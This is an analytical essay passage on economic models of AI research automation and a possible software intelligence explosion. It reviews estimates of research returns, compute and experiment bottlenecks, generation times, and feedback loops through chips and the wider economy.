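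The US figures have a more basic problem. The number of researchers and productivity both rose so smoothly that 67 years of data contain about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations would. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that λ is zero, in which case additional researchers would have had no effect. It would be strange if research effort made no difference, but these data can't establish that it does. For chess, there is some statistical evidence that more testing led to faster progress, although developers may also have tested more when they had promising ideas, which would distort the estimate.

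Modellers have to choose a number anyway. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and the economy, uses 1.25 for software and allows a roughly tenfold range in β.

### Adjusting the estimate for an AI workforce

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used these estimates in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) to argue that better software alone could plausibly produce accelerating progress. Davidson and Houlden then tried to estimate the return once AI had taken over the research in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), starting with the estimate for computer vision and adjusting it five times.

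| Consideration | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|
| Return in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, better prompting and similar methods add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get bigger computers to invent new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Earlier progress has already used up some of the easy gains | 1.2 |

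Their final figure adjusts the r of the basic model by assuming that research needs experiments as well as thinking. Labour and compute count equally in their version, so they multiply λ/β by a half. Progress accelerates if the result, the effective return, is above one. Their median estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

All of these adjustments are guesses, and some are larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold. The adjustment for experiments, for example, lowers the return from 4 to 3. According to the forum's automatic summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a calculation with figures from AI labs cuts the return by a factor of about three for the same reason, which puts it below one.

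The adjustment for capability matters even more to whether the model supports a claim about intelligence. Davidson and Houlden define a doubling of software as any improvement that speeds up AI research as much as running twice as many copies would. They estimate how many such doublings a developer gets by making training twice as efficient and using the savings to train a more capable model. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7 and studies of human productivity about 2.5, so Davidson and Houlden settle on 2. Without this adjustment, the final figure would be 0.6.

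They do also estimate the return from savings in the cost of running a model, ignoring capability. They get a return between 1 and 2 and conclude that acceleration is still fairly likely. But this estimate omits the last three rows of the table. If the same reductions apply, the return is between 0.3 and 0.6, and progress slows down.

On these numbers, acceleration depends on AI researchers getting better at research as well as more numerous. This is closer to Good's idea than a model in which only the number of copies grows, which Ord calls a labour explosion. It also depends on the most speculative number in the calculation, which is how many extra researchers a given improvement in research ability is worth.

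### How fast and how large

Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins when an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Compute does not grow from then on, so all further progress comes from software.

This gives the company 900 times as much research labour, but duplicated work and the need for experiments greatly reduce the gain. With the median values in their equation, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up software progress by a factor of 2.8, and having each think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, for a total of about 15. Estimates from five surveyed AI researchers imply a software speed-up of about 10. Davidson and Houlden choose a median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easier improvements.

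They also have to estimate how far software can improve. There is a limit, since even the best program would not let a calculator do the work of a human expert. To estimate it, they compare AI training with human learning. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 30 years of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. They assume that developers will use about 10²⁸ operations to train the first AI able to automate AI research, which leaves room for a 10,000-fold improvement before AI learns as efficiently as people do. To allow for uncertainty, they use a range from 100-fold to a million-fold.

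People are probably not the most efficient learners possible either. Davidson and Houlden list reasons for thinking so, with a rough factor for each:

- The brain learns from very little data for its size (10 to 100,000).
- An expert spends only a small part of life studying the relevant subject (3 to 10).
- Teaching material could be much better (3 to 300).
- Brains have physical constraints that computers do not, such as slow signals between distant regions (3 to 100).
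- The best human minds are much better than the average one, and combining their advantages might go further (3 to 10).
- Evolution may have missed better ways of learning (3 to 30).
- AI systems could exchange information more directly than people can with language (3 to 10).

These gains multiply to between four and fourteen factors of ten. Davidson and Houlden lower the top of the range to ten because some may overlap. The total distance to the limit is then six to sixteen factors of ten.

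The range is very wide, and even its lower end is far beyond any gain so far. The biggest gain in training efficiency they could find was about a hundredfold over three years, for models at the level of GPT-2. Most of the individual factors are guesses about brains, and an advantage over the brain may not carry over to a neural network that already has some of it. The list gives reasons to think that software has a lot of room to improve, but I would not put much weight on the number.

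As software approaches the limit, the effective return falls steadily to zero. Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities. They measured the results in years of recent AI progress, counting both software and growing compute.

| Amount of progress | Chance of it happening within one year | Chance of it happening within four months |
|---|---|---|
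| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

They think 30 years' worth of progress in one year is unlikely without a radically new approach to AI. They call the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and trust at most the first digit of each result.

If every quantity takes its median value, the initial jump in speed matters more than the feedback loop that follows. Software starts out progressing eight times as fast as before. The pace rises by only about 16 per cent over the first eight doublings, by which point the effective return has fallen below one and progress begins to slow. Software doubles about 26 times in the first year, which corresponds to a little over three years of ordinary AI progress. It would have doubled 32 times if the pace had stayed at its initial level, so over the year the later slowdown more than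 cancels out the early acceleration.

Much more dramatic outcomes require both a high return and a distant limit. The chance that progress accelerates at all after the initial jump is about 60 per cent, but this follows directly from choosing a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the effective return, with equal weight on equal percentage steps. Dropping the adjustment for capability would change the range to 0.2 to 1.8 and reduce the chance to less than 30 per cent.

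In recent years, better software and more hardware have together increased the effective compute behind AI roughly tenfold a year. Halving the computation an algorithm needs doubles effective compute, just as doubling the hardware does. An intelligence explosion that produced six years of progress at this rate would increase effective compute a millionfold. Davidson and Houlden cite a guess by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that this might allow 1,000 times as many copies of an AI, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. The growth equation gives the millionfold increase but not the gain in ability, which is Greenblatt's guess.

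### Why a singularity needs ever shorter generations

If the return stayed above one forever, A would become infinite at a definite date under the basic equation. Ord argues that this prediction depends heavily on the form of the equation, since growth under dA/dt = A · log A is also faster than exponential, but A stays finite at every date.

Whether A reaches infinity in a finite time depends on how fast its doubling times shrink. With a power of A above one, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so the total time is finite, as in the 15-year example. With A · log A, the growth rate is proportional to the number of doublings so far, so the nth doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n. These times approach zero, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so A never reaches infinity.

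This equation could apply if AI researchers helped each other slightly, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number. Ord admits that this is a narrow case. The equation would no longer apply if researchers duplicated even a little work or if new ideas became even slightly harder to find, and he would treat the case as a footnote if it were the only reason to doubt the singularity.

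Ord's stronger argument is that AI does not improve continuously. In the equation, every tiny improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time.

Suppose the first generation takes 12 months, the next 6, then 3, halving each time. However many generations there are, they never take more than 24 months in total. If each doubles algorithmic efficiency, there is a singularity after two years. But the tenth generation has to be finished in about 17 hours and the twentieth in about one minute, including all training and testing.

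If every generation takes at least a month, the first four still take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, but each later one takes a month. Five generations are complete after 23.5 months, ten after 28.5 and twenty after 38.5. There is no singularity at two years or any other date, but efficiency still doubles every month, or grows about 4,000-fold each year.

Ord proves that a singularity requires both that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time and that their improvements add up without limit. If the nth generation takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A, the improvements are enormous, but there is no singularity because the generation times add up to infinity. There is a singularity if the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A.

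It is hard to see how generation times could approach zero. An AI might rewrite the software that organises its own work in seconds, but Ord expects this loop to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else about the AI changes. Better methods for training a model from scratch take months to develop and use, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology could take decades.

Eth and Davidson partly answer this by pointing out that better algorithms have also made training runs and experiments more efficient, so developers could use some of the gains to make each generation faster. Davidson and Houlden tested a variant of their simulation in which training time has to halve whenever the pace of progress doubles, and the results barely changed. This is unsurprising in the median case, where a 16 per cent rise in pace only requires training to become about 14 per cent shorter.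 Ord's criticism therefore doesn't undermine their forecast of several years' progress in one year, because that forecast doesn't depend on generation times approaching zero.

Self-sustaining acceleration is still possible with a minimum generation time. If each generation brings a larger percentage improvement than the last, growth keeps speeding up even when every generation takes exactly a month. Whether r is above one still determines whether growth accelerates or slows down, but an r above one no longer implies a singularity.

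Ord thinks it quite plausible that each generation of AI will bring the same percentage improvement. In that case AI would go through four phases. First, human researchers produce steady exponential growth. Second, as AI takes over more of their work, generations get shorter and growth accelerates. Third, once generations are as short as they can be, growth is exponential again, but much faster. Fourth, AI approaches some limit and levels off. Only the second phase is an intelligence explosion in the sense of a rising growth rate, though the third could be just as disruptive.

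This makes it harder to recognise a coming singularity from the data. If a measure of AI grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, and its monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, it would be finite at every date. But someone who fitted the power-law model to those first three months might conclude that it was heading for infinity. Whether there is a singularity depends on the entire future path, so an estimate of r above one is evidence about the measured range of A and much weaker evidence about what happens beyond it. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

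## Human tasks, computing power and data as limits on AI research

In the basic feedback equation, labour is the only input to research, so a company that doubles its AI workforce also doubles its research effort. In practice, AI research also needs experiments and, for now, people to do some of the work. If an essential input does not grow, progress can slow even when r is above one.

Computer scientists call the simplest version of this limit Amdahl's law. Suppose a research project takes ten hours, nine of thinking and one of waiting for an experiment to run. Even if AI makes the thinking instantaneous, the project still takes an hour, so research becomes at most ten times faster.

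The table shows this project in the feedback loop, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, so r = 1.2. AI does all the thinking, which speeds up in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, while the experiment always takes an hour. All figures are multiples of the starting value.

| Algorithmic efficiency | Research effort, thinking only | Growth rate, thinking only | Research effort with experiments | Growth rate with experiments |
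|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.07 | 1.8 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.26 | 5.3 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.58 | 9.2 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 9.9 | 0.13 |

Growth keeps accelerating without experiments, but with them it speeds up by about 1 per cent and starts to slow once efficiency has risen by 80 per cent. Research effort can never exceed ten times its original level, so in the long run progress slows just as it does with a fixed human staff.

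### When money can move to the bottleneck

Amdahl's law treats the time taken by tasks that aren't sped up as fixed, but a laboratory that saves money on thinking can spend it on more experiments. Benjamin Jones (2025), who has also written with Aghion and Charles Jones, allows for this in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. In his model, a research team divides a fixed budget among many tasks. Machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI, do some of the tasks, and people do the rest. The tasks are poor substitutes for each other.

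How much a small improvement in machines speeds up research depends only on their share of the research budget. In the United States, about two thirds of research spending goes to labour. If the remaining third is all counted as spending on machines, making them 1 per cent more productive speeds up research by about a third of a per cent.

For large improvements, the elasticity of substitution between tasks also matters. His main examples use 0.5, the value implied by Amdahl's law. At that value, if machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, research speeds up by a factor of 2.25, which is 1.5 times 1.5. The first 1.5 comes from removing the machine tasks, which were a third of the problem. The second comes from moving the machines' third of the budget to the human tasks, which increases spending on them by half.

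| What AI achieves | Initial speed-up of research |
|---|---|
| Becomes infinitely good at half the tasks machines already do | 1.44 |
| Becomes infinitely good at all the tasks machines already do | 2.25 |
| Takes over all human tasks, but is no better than current machines | 2.25 |
| Becomes infinitely good and takes over a quarter of human tasks | 4 |
| Becomes infinitely good and takes over nine tenths of human tasks | 225 |

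The third row assumes that machines start with half of all tasks. The last figure is far above ten because the researchers freed from the automated tasks can all work on the remaining tenth.

Research can become ten times faster only if AI takes over at least about half of human research tasks, however good it is at them. If it takes over 60 per cent of them, it would have to become roughly 100 times as productive, and at 80 per cent roughly ten times. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". On these assumptions, even that would not make research ten times faster if it could do only a minority of the tasks.

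The elasticity of 0.5 has some empirical support. An earlier study that Benjamin Jones co-wrote found a median close to that value across hundreds of scientific and technical fields. But the study looked at how the contributions of different people combine, so it is only indirect evidence about people and machines. Benjamin Jones also argues, much as Charles Jones does about transistors, that computers calculate enormously faster than people but economics has not sped up to match. This is good evidence about tools that do one task, but weaker evidence about AI that takes over one task after another, which has very large effects in his own model.

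He thinks superintelligent AI could speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously, because nearly all of the work is thinking, but might do much less for drug development. AI research is software design that also requires many experiments. In an intelligence explosion based on software alone, the number of chips is fixed, so the company cannot use its savings to buy more. In the example with machines, research would then speed up by a factor of 1.5 instead of 2.25.

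### Can better thinking replace experiments?

AI researchers might need fewer experiments if they designed them better or learned more from small ones. But some ideas may need a test that uses a lot of compute, no matter how clever the researcher is. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* is a first attempt to measure the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental compute at AI companies.

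In their model, AI can do everything a human researcher does, and all compute is fixed. The condition for an explosion depends on this elasticity:

- If it is above one, the condition is λ > β, as in the basic model.
- If it is exactly one, λ multiplied by labour's weight in research must exceed β. With equal weights for labour and compute, this halves the return to research, which is the adjustment Davidson and Houlden make.
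- If it is below one, β must be negative, so that every discovery makes the next one easier.

The last condition is so strict that, if it held, a fixed number of human researchers could also produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find the condition implausible, so they think an elasticity below one more or less rules out an explosion from software alone.

They estimate the elasticity from how companies respond to prices. Suppose researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute. A company that keeps its costs down will use more compute per researcher, and the elasticity determines how much more. At an elasticity of 2 it uses four times as much, and at 0.5 only 41 per cent more. In general:

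ln(compute / labour) = σ · ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

The elasticity σ is the slope of the line through the data. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, but not every company in every year, so there are only 27 observations. Headcounts come from the data company PitchBook and include all staff, because PitchBook does not count researchers separately. Some wages come from company accounts, and others are estimates from job advertisements and salary websites. The price of compute is what cloud providers charged for the chips each company probably used.

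Nobody publishes how much compute most of these companies use for experiments, so Whitfill and Wu assume it is always a third of estimated training compute. They base this ratio on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

The baseline estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies shifted their spending towards it, as they would if compute and labor were good substitutes.

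The second version assumes that experiments have to grow with the models. A trick that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so this version counts how many experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, because the models grew so quickly. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they could not replace experiments with researchers. The estimated elasticity of substitution is now −0.10. The economic model does not allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

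Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods.

| Version | σ for compute | σ for frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024, when AI may already have helped | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind, which has the best wage data | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
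| Using local wages to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout. This is true of the last column, but in the fifth row the estimate for compute falls below the threshold of one.

An elasticity of 0.89 would still limit research much less than an elasticity of zero. If labour and compute start out equally important, unlimited labour could raise research effort more than 300-fold before the shortage of compute stopped it. With an elasticity of 0.5, research effort could only double. Growth eventually slows if the elasticity is below one, rather than accelerating forever, but a value just below one still allows a great deal of progress first.

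The estimate for frontier-scale experiments has a more serious problem. If experimental compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier-scale experiments a company can run never changes, so the data contain no variation in the input being studied. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time. The estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into experiments implies a ratio of about nine to one, not one to three. A ratio that was wrong but constant would not bias the elasticity, but such a large disagreement about one company in one year gives little confidence that the ratio was constant.

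Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, later called these findings inconclusive. They say it is still unclear whether the need for experimental compute rises with model size. Ideally, they say, an AI company would give its teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. They also suggest the much cheaper method of asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

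How much research depends on experiments may differ between problems. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, a draft essay, compares research to looking for the best spot in a landscape. If the heights are random, the only way to learn about a spot is to test it. If the landscape has some hidden structure, a better thinker can predict where to look and needs fewer tests. Whitfill and Wu's second version also includes a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, but holds it constant. If AI kept getting better at this, the same chips would provide more and more useful experiments, and computing power would limit research less.

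### Cheaper AI labour and fewer human tasks

Whitfill and Wu assume that AI can already do everything a researcher does. In Tadepalli's model, people always do some of the tasks, but their share can shrink towards zero. Better AI technology, A, helps research in two ways. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of those tasks it gets done per unit of inference compute. Both improve as technology advances:

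share of tasks left to people = A^(−μ)

efficiency = c · A^η

The exponent μ measures how quickly better technology removes human tasks, η measures how quickly it makes AI labour cheaper, and c is a constant. With the number of people and chips fixed, a self-sustaining acceleration requires two conditions:

λη > β

λμ > (1 − σ)β

The first condition comes from the basic model, with η added because a doubling of technology may not exactly double efficiency. The second condition is about people, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which is below one. The lower σ is, the more the remaining human tasks slow down the rest, and the faster they have to disappear.

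The example of a company with 100 human researchers and a σ of 0.5 shows why both conditions are necessary. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks and AI labour becomes unlimited, the researchers can all concentrate on the remaining 10 per cent, and the company achieves as much as 10,000 researchers would without AI. But because of the Baumol effect, it can't achieve more than that until AI learns to do more tasks.

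Suppose instead that AI learns more tasks but never gets more efficient, and that the company's chips can do the work of 1,000 researchers. Total research effort can't exceed the work of 1,100 researchers, because each new task takes chips away from the others. Learning more tasks raises the limit on research effort, but AI must also become more efficient to supply the labour needed to reach that limit.

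Research is never fully automated in this model, yet an explosion is possible if the human share shrinks fast enough. The model's conditions for an explosion are therefore easier to check against current data than conditions that assume full automation. Tadepalli divides the growth rate of each kind of progress by the growth rate of research input, as in the shortcut for estimating r. He calls the results efficiency returns and capability returns, and both must exceed one for an explosion to occur.

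For efficiency returns, he estimates that AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year while the number of researchers has grown about 2.4-fold. His main source tracks the inference compute needed to reach a fixed score on a graduate-level science test. He combines it with three estimates of training efficiency.

Capability is harder to measure because there is no public list of all AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon defined by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task an AI system completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 per cent of its growth to better software and the rest to more training compute. He estimates from the lengths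 of 96 METR tasks that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. He takes his value for σ, 0.61, from *GATE*.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of the simulations. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Efficiency has the lower returns in 80 per cent of simulations, and its growth rate accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs together. Explosions occur in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth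 and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

The capability estimate may be less reliable than it appears, because METR chose its tasks to test AI systems, and their lengths may not match how AI researchers spend their working hours. Long tasks also differ from short ones in more than length, so an AI could meet the time threshold and still lack the judgement to choose a research direction.

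The efficiency estimate is close enough to one that small changes matter. Tadepalli measures past research input by the number of staff, but experimental compute also grew and presumably contributed to progress. Cunningham and colleagues include compute and assume that total research input tripled every year. With that figure, Tadepalli's efficiency returns would be about 0.84, and there would be no explosion at the central estimates.

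Compute in this model means only inference compute, so progress could still slow down for lack of chips for training or experiments even if both of Tadepalli's conditions hold. The symbol σ has a different meaning in Tadepalli's paper than in Whitfill and Wu's, where it describes how easily research labour, whether human or AI, can replace experiments. Tadepalli uses it for how easily one research task can replace another, and therefore how easily AI labour can make up for scarce people. A high value in one paper is not evidence of a high value in the other, even though Tadepalli cites Whitfill and Wu's results when discussing the range for his own σ.

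Tadepalli's model also leaves out something that would make an explosion more likely. Capability counts only tasks that people can already do. If AI becomes far better than any person at choosing research directions, the model treats this as higher efficiency on that task, as if many copies of a mediocre researcher could do the same. Tadepalli objects to this assumption for research as a whole but accepts it within each task. His "capability" therefore measures the breadth of an AI's abilities, and the model has no separate measure of their depth.

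### Improvements out of reach

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, deal with depth more directly. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can eventually find all of them, while AI agents work faster and more cheaply but only reach the low ones. If h is the share of apples within the agents' reach, the share still on the tree is:

h · e^(−p−q) + (1 − h) · e^(−p)

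Here p is the amount of searching by people and q the amount by agents. The second term does not contain q, so the agents collect none of the high apples, however long they search.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples, 60 low and 40 high, and people have already picked half of each. Agents can quickly pick the remaining 30 low apples, but they can't reach the 20 high ones, and running them again doesn't help. If people were picking a tenth of the remaining apples every month before the agents ran, they will still pick a tenth every month afterwards. The agents produce a jump in progress but don't change its proportional rate afterwards.

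This differs from the basic model, where more AI labour permanently speeds up research. It also makes it harder to say how many researchers an AI system is equivalent to. Cunningham and Shetty estimated that the agents of March 2026 could improve a well-studied algorithm as much as a professional could in a week to a month (they give both figures), but running an agent twice does not double the improvement.

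Their evidence comes from a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.4 over 77 records, most of them set by people. One human contribution, a new optimisation method called Muon, cut the time by 21 per cent, and large AI developers later adopted it. Two contributions by AI systems used standard programming techniques and saved about 1 per cent each. In another project, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to his own training code over two days. It found about 20 that worked, for a total improvement of around 11 per cent. Karpathy had missed all of them, but he did not consider them groundbreaking.

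These examples are from early 2026 or before, and newer agents may be able to make harder improvements. Under the model, each stronger generation brings another jump. If the jumps come often enough, progress will look smooth. Progress becomes self-sustaining if each generation, without human help, improves the next by more than it was itself improved. Whether this happens depends on how many improvements are only slightly too hard for current agents.

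The fixed tree is a reasonable picture of one algorithm that people have worked on for years. It is less convincing for a whole field because, as Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge, a discovery like Muon creates new low apples. Tadepalli also objects that they treat AI labour as abundant, which removes the need for efficiency. Still, both models contradict the assumption that enough copies of a weak researcher can do anything a strong one can.

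Different parts of AI development may also have differently shaped trees. Agents can test a new prompt in minutes, but testing whether a change to the initial training works at full scale is slow and expensive. Cunningham and colleagues show that uneven progress can produce a "growth spurt". Suppose a training run spends half its compute on each of two processes, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them to almost nothing. Overall efficiency roughly doubles, and then progress stalls until AI can improve the other process.

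### Is data a separate limit?

AI models learn from data, which more researchers or chips don't automatically provide. Whether data is a separate limit depends on what algorithmic progress consists of, and Cunningham and colleagues cite two opposing views. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is actually better data. If he is right, a loop that improves only algorithms leaves out the main source of past gains. Anson Ho and co-authors argue that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that better algorithms can learn the same things from less text. In that case, research itself makes up for a shortage of data.

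The two views are partly about different kinds of data. Filtering the text used for initial training seems to bring a one-time gain, while the data for later training is easier to expand. Much of this later data comes from reinforcement learning environments, which are artificial tasks where a model practises and receives a score. Cunningham and colleagues think AI systems could help design these environments. Data would then be a product of AI research labour instead of a fixed input.

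This seems more plausible for some abilities than for others. A computer can check a proof or time a program, so AI can generate practice tasks in mathematics and coding almost without limit. Business decisions and long-term research plans are much harder to score automatically, and their results may take years to arrive.

Experimental compute limits how fast research can improve algorithms, while in Cunningham and colleagues' model, data limits how much those algorithms improve what AI can do. If data ran short only for work other than optimising algorithms, algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while broader abilities improved much more slowly. AI companies publish very little about what they spend on data, so outsiders cannot yet tell how closely this matches the current situation.

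## Feedback through chips, investment and the wider economy

If AI companies could keep adding computing power, a shortage of it would hold back AI research much less. AI could help them add more by improving chip designs, or by raising economic output and so the money available for chips. Each of these creates a feedback loop in addition to the one in software.

Better software may also need more compute to pay off. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones, and illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

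capability = min(A, T) · T

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, T is training compute, and the brackets pick the smaller of the two. If T is 100, raising A from 1 to 100 raises capability from 100 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect until T grows. A software explosion on fixed compute would then stall. However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because compute was growing. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have found different ones.

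### Three loops with different delays

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Hadshar, MacAskill and Davidson (2025) describe separate feedback loops for software, chip technology and chip production. They expect AI to take over software research first and chip production last. They also estimate how much each loop could increase effective compute before it reaches physical limits, and express this as a number of capability jumps, each the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

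| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Possible gain in effective compute | Jumps in capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Develops better algorithms and training data | Training new models (shortest) | 10¹³ | About 4 |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips | Developing and introducing new designs | 10⁶ | About 2 |
| Chip production | Builds more chips, with the help of robots | Building factories (longest) | 10⁵, and another 10⁹ using all the sun's energy | About 2 to 5 |

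A commenter on the paper pointed out that the sun's energy output is well known, while the limits of software and chip technology are very speculative.

The delays matter because software could improve a lot while the other loops are getting started. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses an estimate that better software alone halves the compute needed to train a given model every 4.5 months. In its example, λ exceeds β by 0.39, and software progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. Each doubling is shorter than the last, so this takes about 17 months, and building a chip factory can easily take longer.

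But the slower loops may be better at sustaining acceleration. Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, gave subjective estimates of the chance that each loop could do so by itself: about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These are plausible partly because a second factory can use the same ideas as the first, so it matters less if new ideas are hard to find.

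### How weak loops can add up

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research sectors as a network in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. Growth can then accelerate even if no sector could sustain the acceleration by itself.

The table describes a model economy with two sectors, software and chips. It shows how much faster each sector's technology improves when the level of technology in one of them is 1 per cent higher.

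| | 1% better software | 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of software progress | +0.6% | +0.5% |
| Pace of chip progress | +0.5% | +0.6% |

Pace here means the absolute amount of progress per year, so the relative growth rate rises only if the pace increases by a larger percentage than the level of the technology. If only software or only chips get 1 per cent better, the pace of that technology rises by 0.6 per cent and its relative growth rate falls by about 0.4 per cent. But if both get 1 per cent better, the pace of each rises by 1.1 per cent (0.6 from its own improvement and 0.5 from the other's), and both relative growth rates rise.

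This table of numbers is a matrix, and 1.1 is its dominant eigenvalue. An eigenvalue is a number by which a matrix multiplies some mix of inputs without changing their proportions. For 1.1, that mix is an equal improvement in both sectors. The matrix also has an eigenvalue of 0.1, for a mix where one sector improves and the other gets worse by the same percentage, but the larger eigenvalue determines the long-run outcome.

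You can see why by starting with a 1 per cent improvement in software alone and applying the matrix repeatedly. The figures for software and chips go from 1 and 0 to 0.6 and 0.5, then to 0.61 and 0.60, then to 0.666 and 0.665. They quickly become almost equal, and their sum grows by a factor of 1.1 each time.

Growth accelerates if the dominant eigenvalue exceeds one. With a single sector, this is the condition that r is above one. In the next table, each sector's effect on itself stays at 0.6 while its effect on the other varies. Both sectors start at a level of 1 and a growth rate of 10 per cent a year.

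| Effect on the other sector | Dominant eigenvalue | Level after 50 years | Growth rate after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 16 | 3.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 58 | 6.7% |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 148 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1,024 | 20% |

The links have to run both ways. If better chips help software research but better software doesn't help chip research, the eigenvalue is only 0.6, no matter how much better chips help. If the links are 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.5 each, the eigenvalue is 0.9 and growth slows down.

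The model of the whole economy adds more rows and columns. One is for capital, because higher output pays for more chips, which run more AI workers and so raise output again. Cunningham and colleagues point out that "output" can also mean the revenue of a single AI company. A company whose better models attract more customers can buy more chips long before AI has a visible effect on GDP.

### What the six-year singularity depends on

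In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to recent trends in AI, a singularity follows within six years when AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues about the paper, also covers the case where AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector. The threshold for explosive growth is then 13 per cent of tasks, and 8 per cent is enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate.

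A simplified version of the model helps to show where these results come from. Suppose that AI labour equals the number of chips times their performance times software efficiency. Research uses only labour, the human workforce is fixed, and the economy saves a constant share of its output. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is one. If AI labour grows by 1 per cent and AI does a share f of chip research, research input there grows by f per cent and chip performance eventually by r · f per cent. This makes AI labour grow further. Growth accelerates if a 1 per cent increase in AI labour leads to more than another 1 per cent through all routes combined:

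r(software) · f(software) + r(chips) · f(chips) + r(other) · f(other) / s + f(production) > 1

Here s is labour's share of income. Dividing by s accounts for the extra capital that a more productive economy accumulates. The table assumes that s is 60 per cent and that r is 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for other research.

| Where AI does the work | Contribution with 13.3% of tasks everywhere | Contribution with all software research and 5% elsewhere |
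|---|---|---|
| Software research | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Chip research | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Other research | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Production, including chip factories | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.33 |

This gives the same 13 per cent threshold as the full model, but here automating a task in chip research matters five times as much as automating one in the production of final goods, rather than about ten times as much.

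The 13 per cent threshold depends mostly on chips. Chip research has historically had much weaker diminishing returns than other research, and if its r were 1 instead of 5, the threshold would be 28 per cent. The scenario with full software automation depends mostly on software. Growth still accelerates if r for chips is 1, but if r for software is 0.6, the total is 0.93 and it slows down. The estimates of r for software are too uncertain to rule this out.

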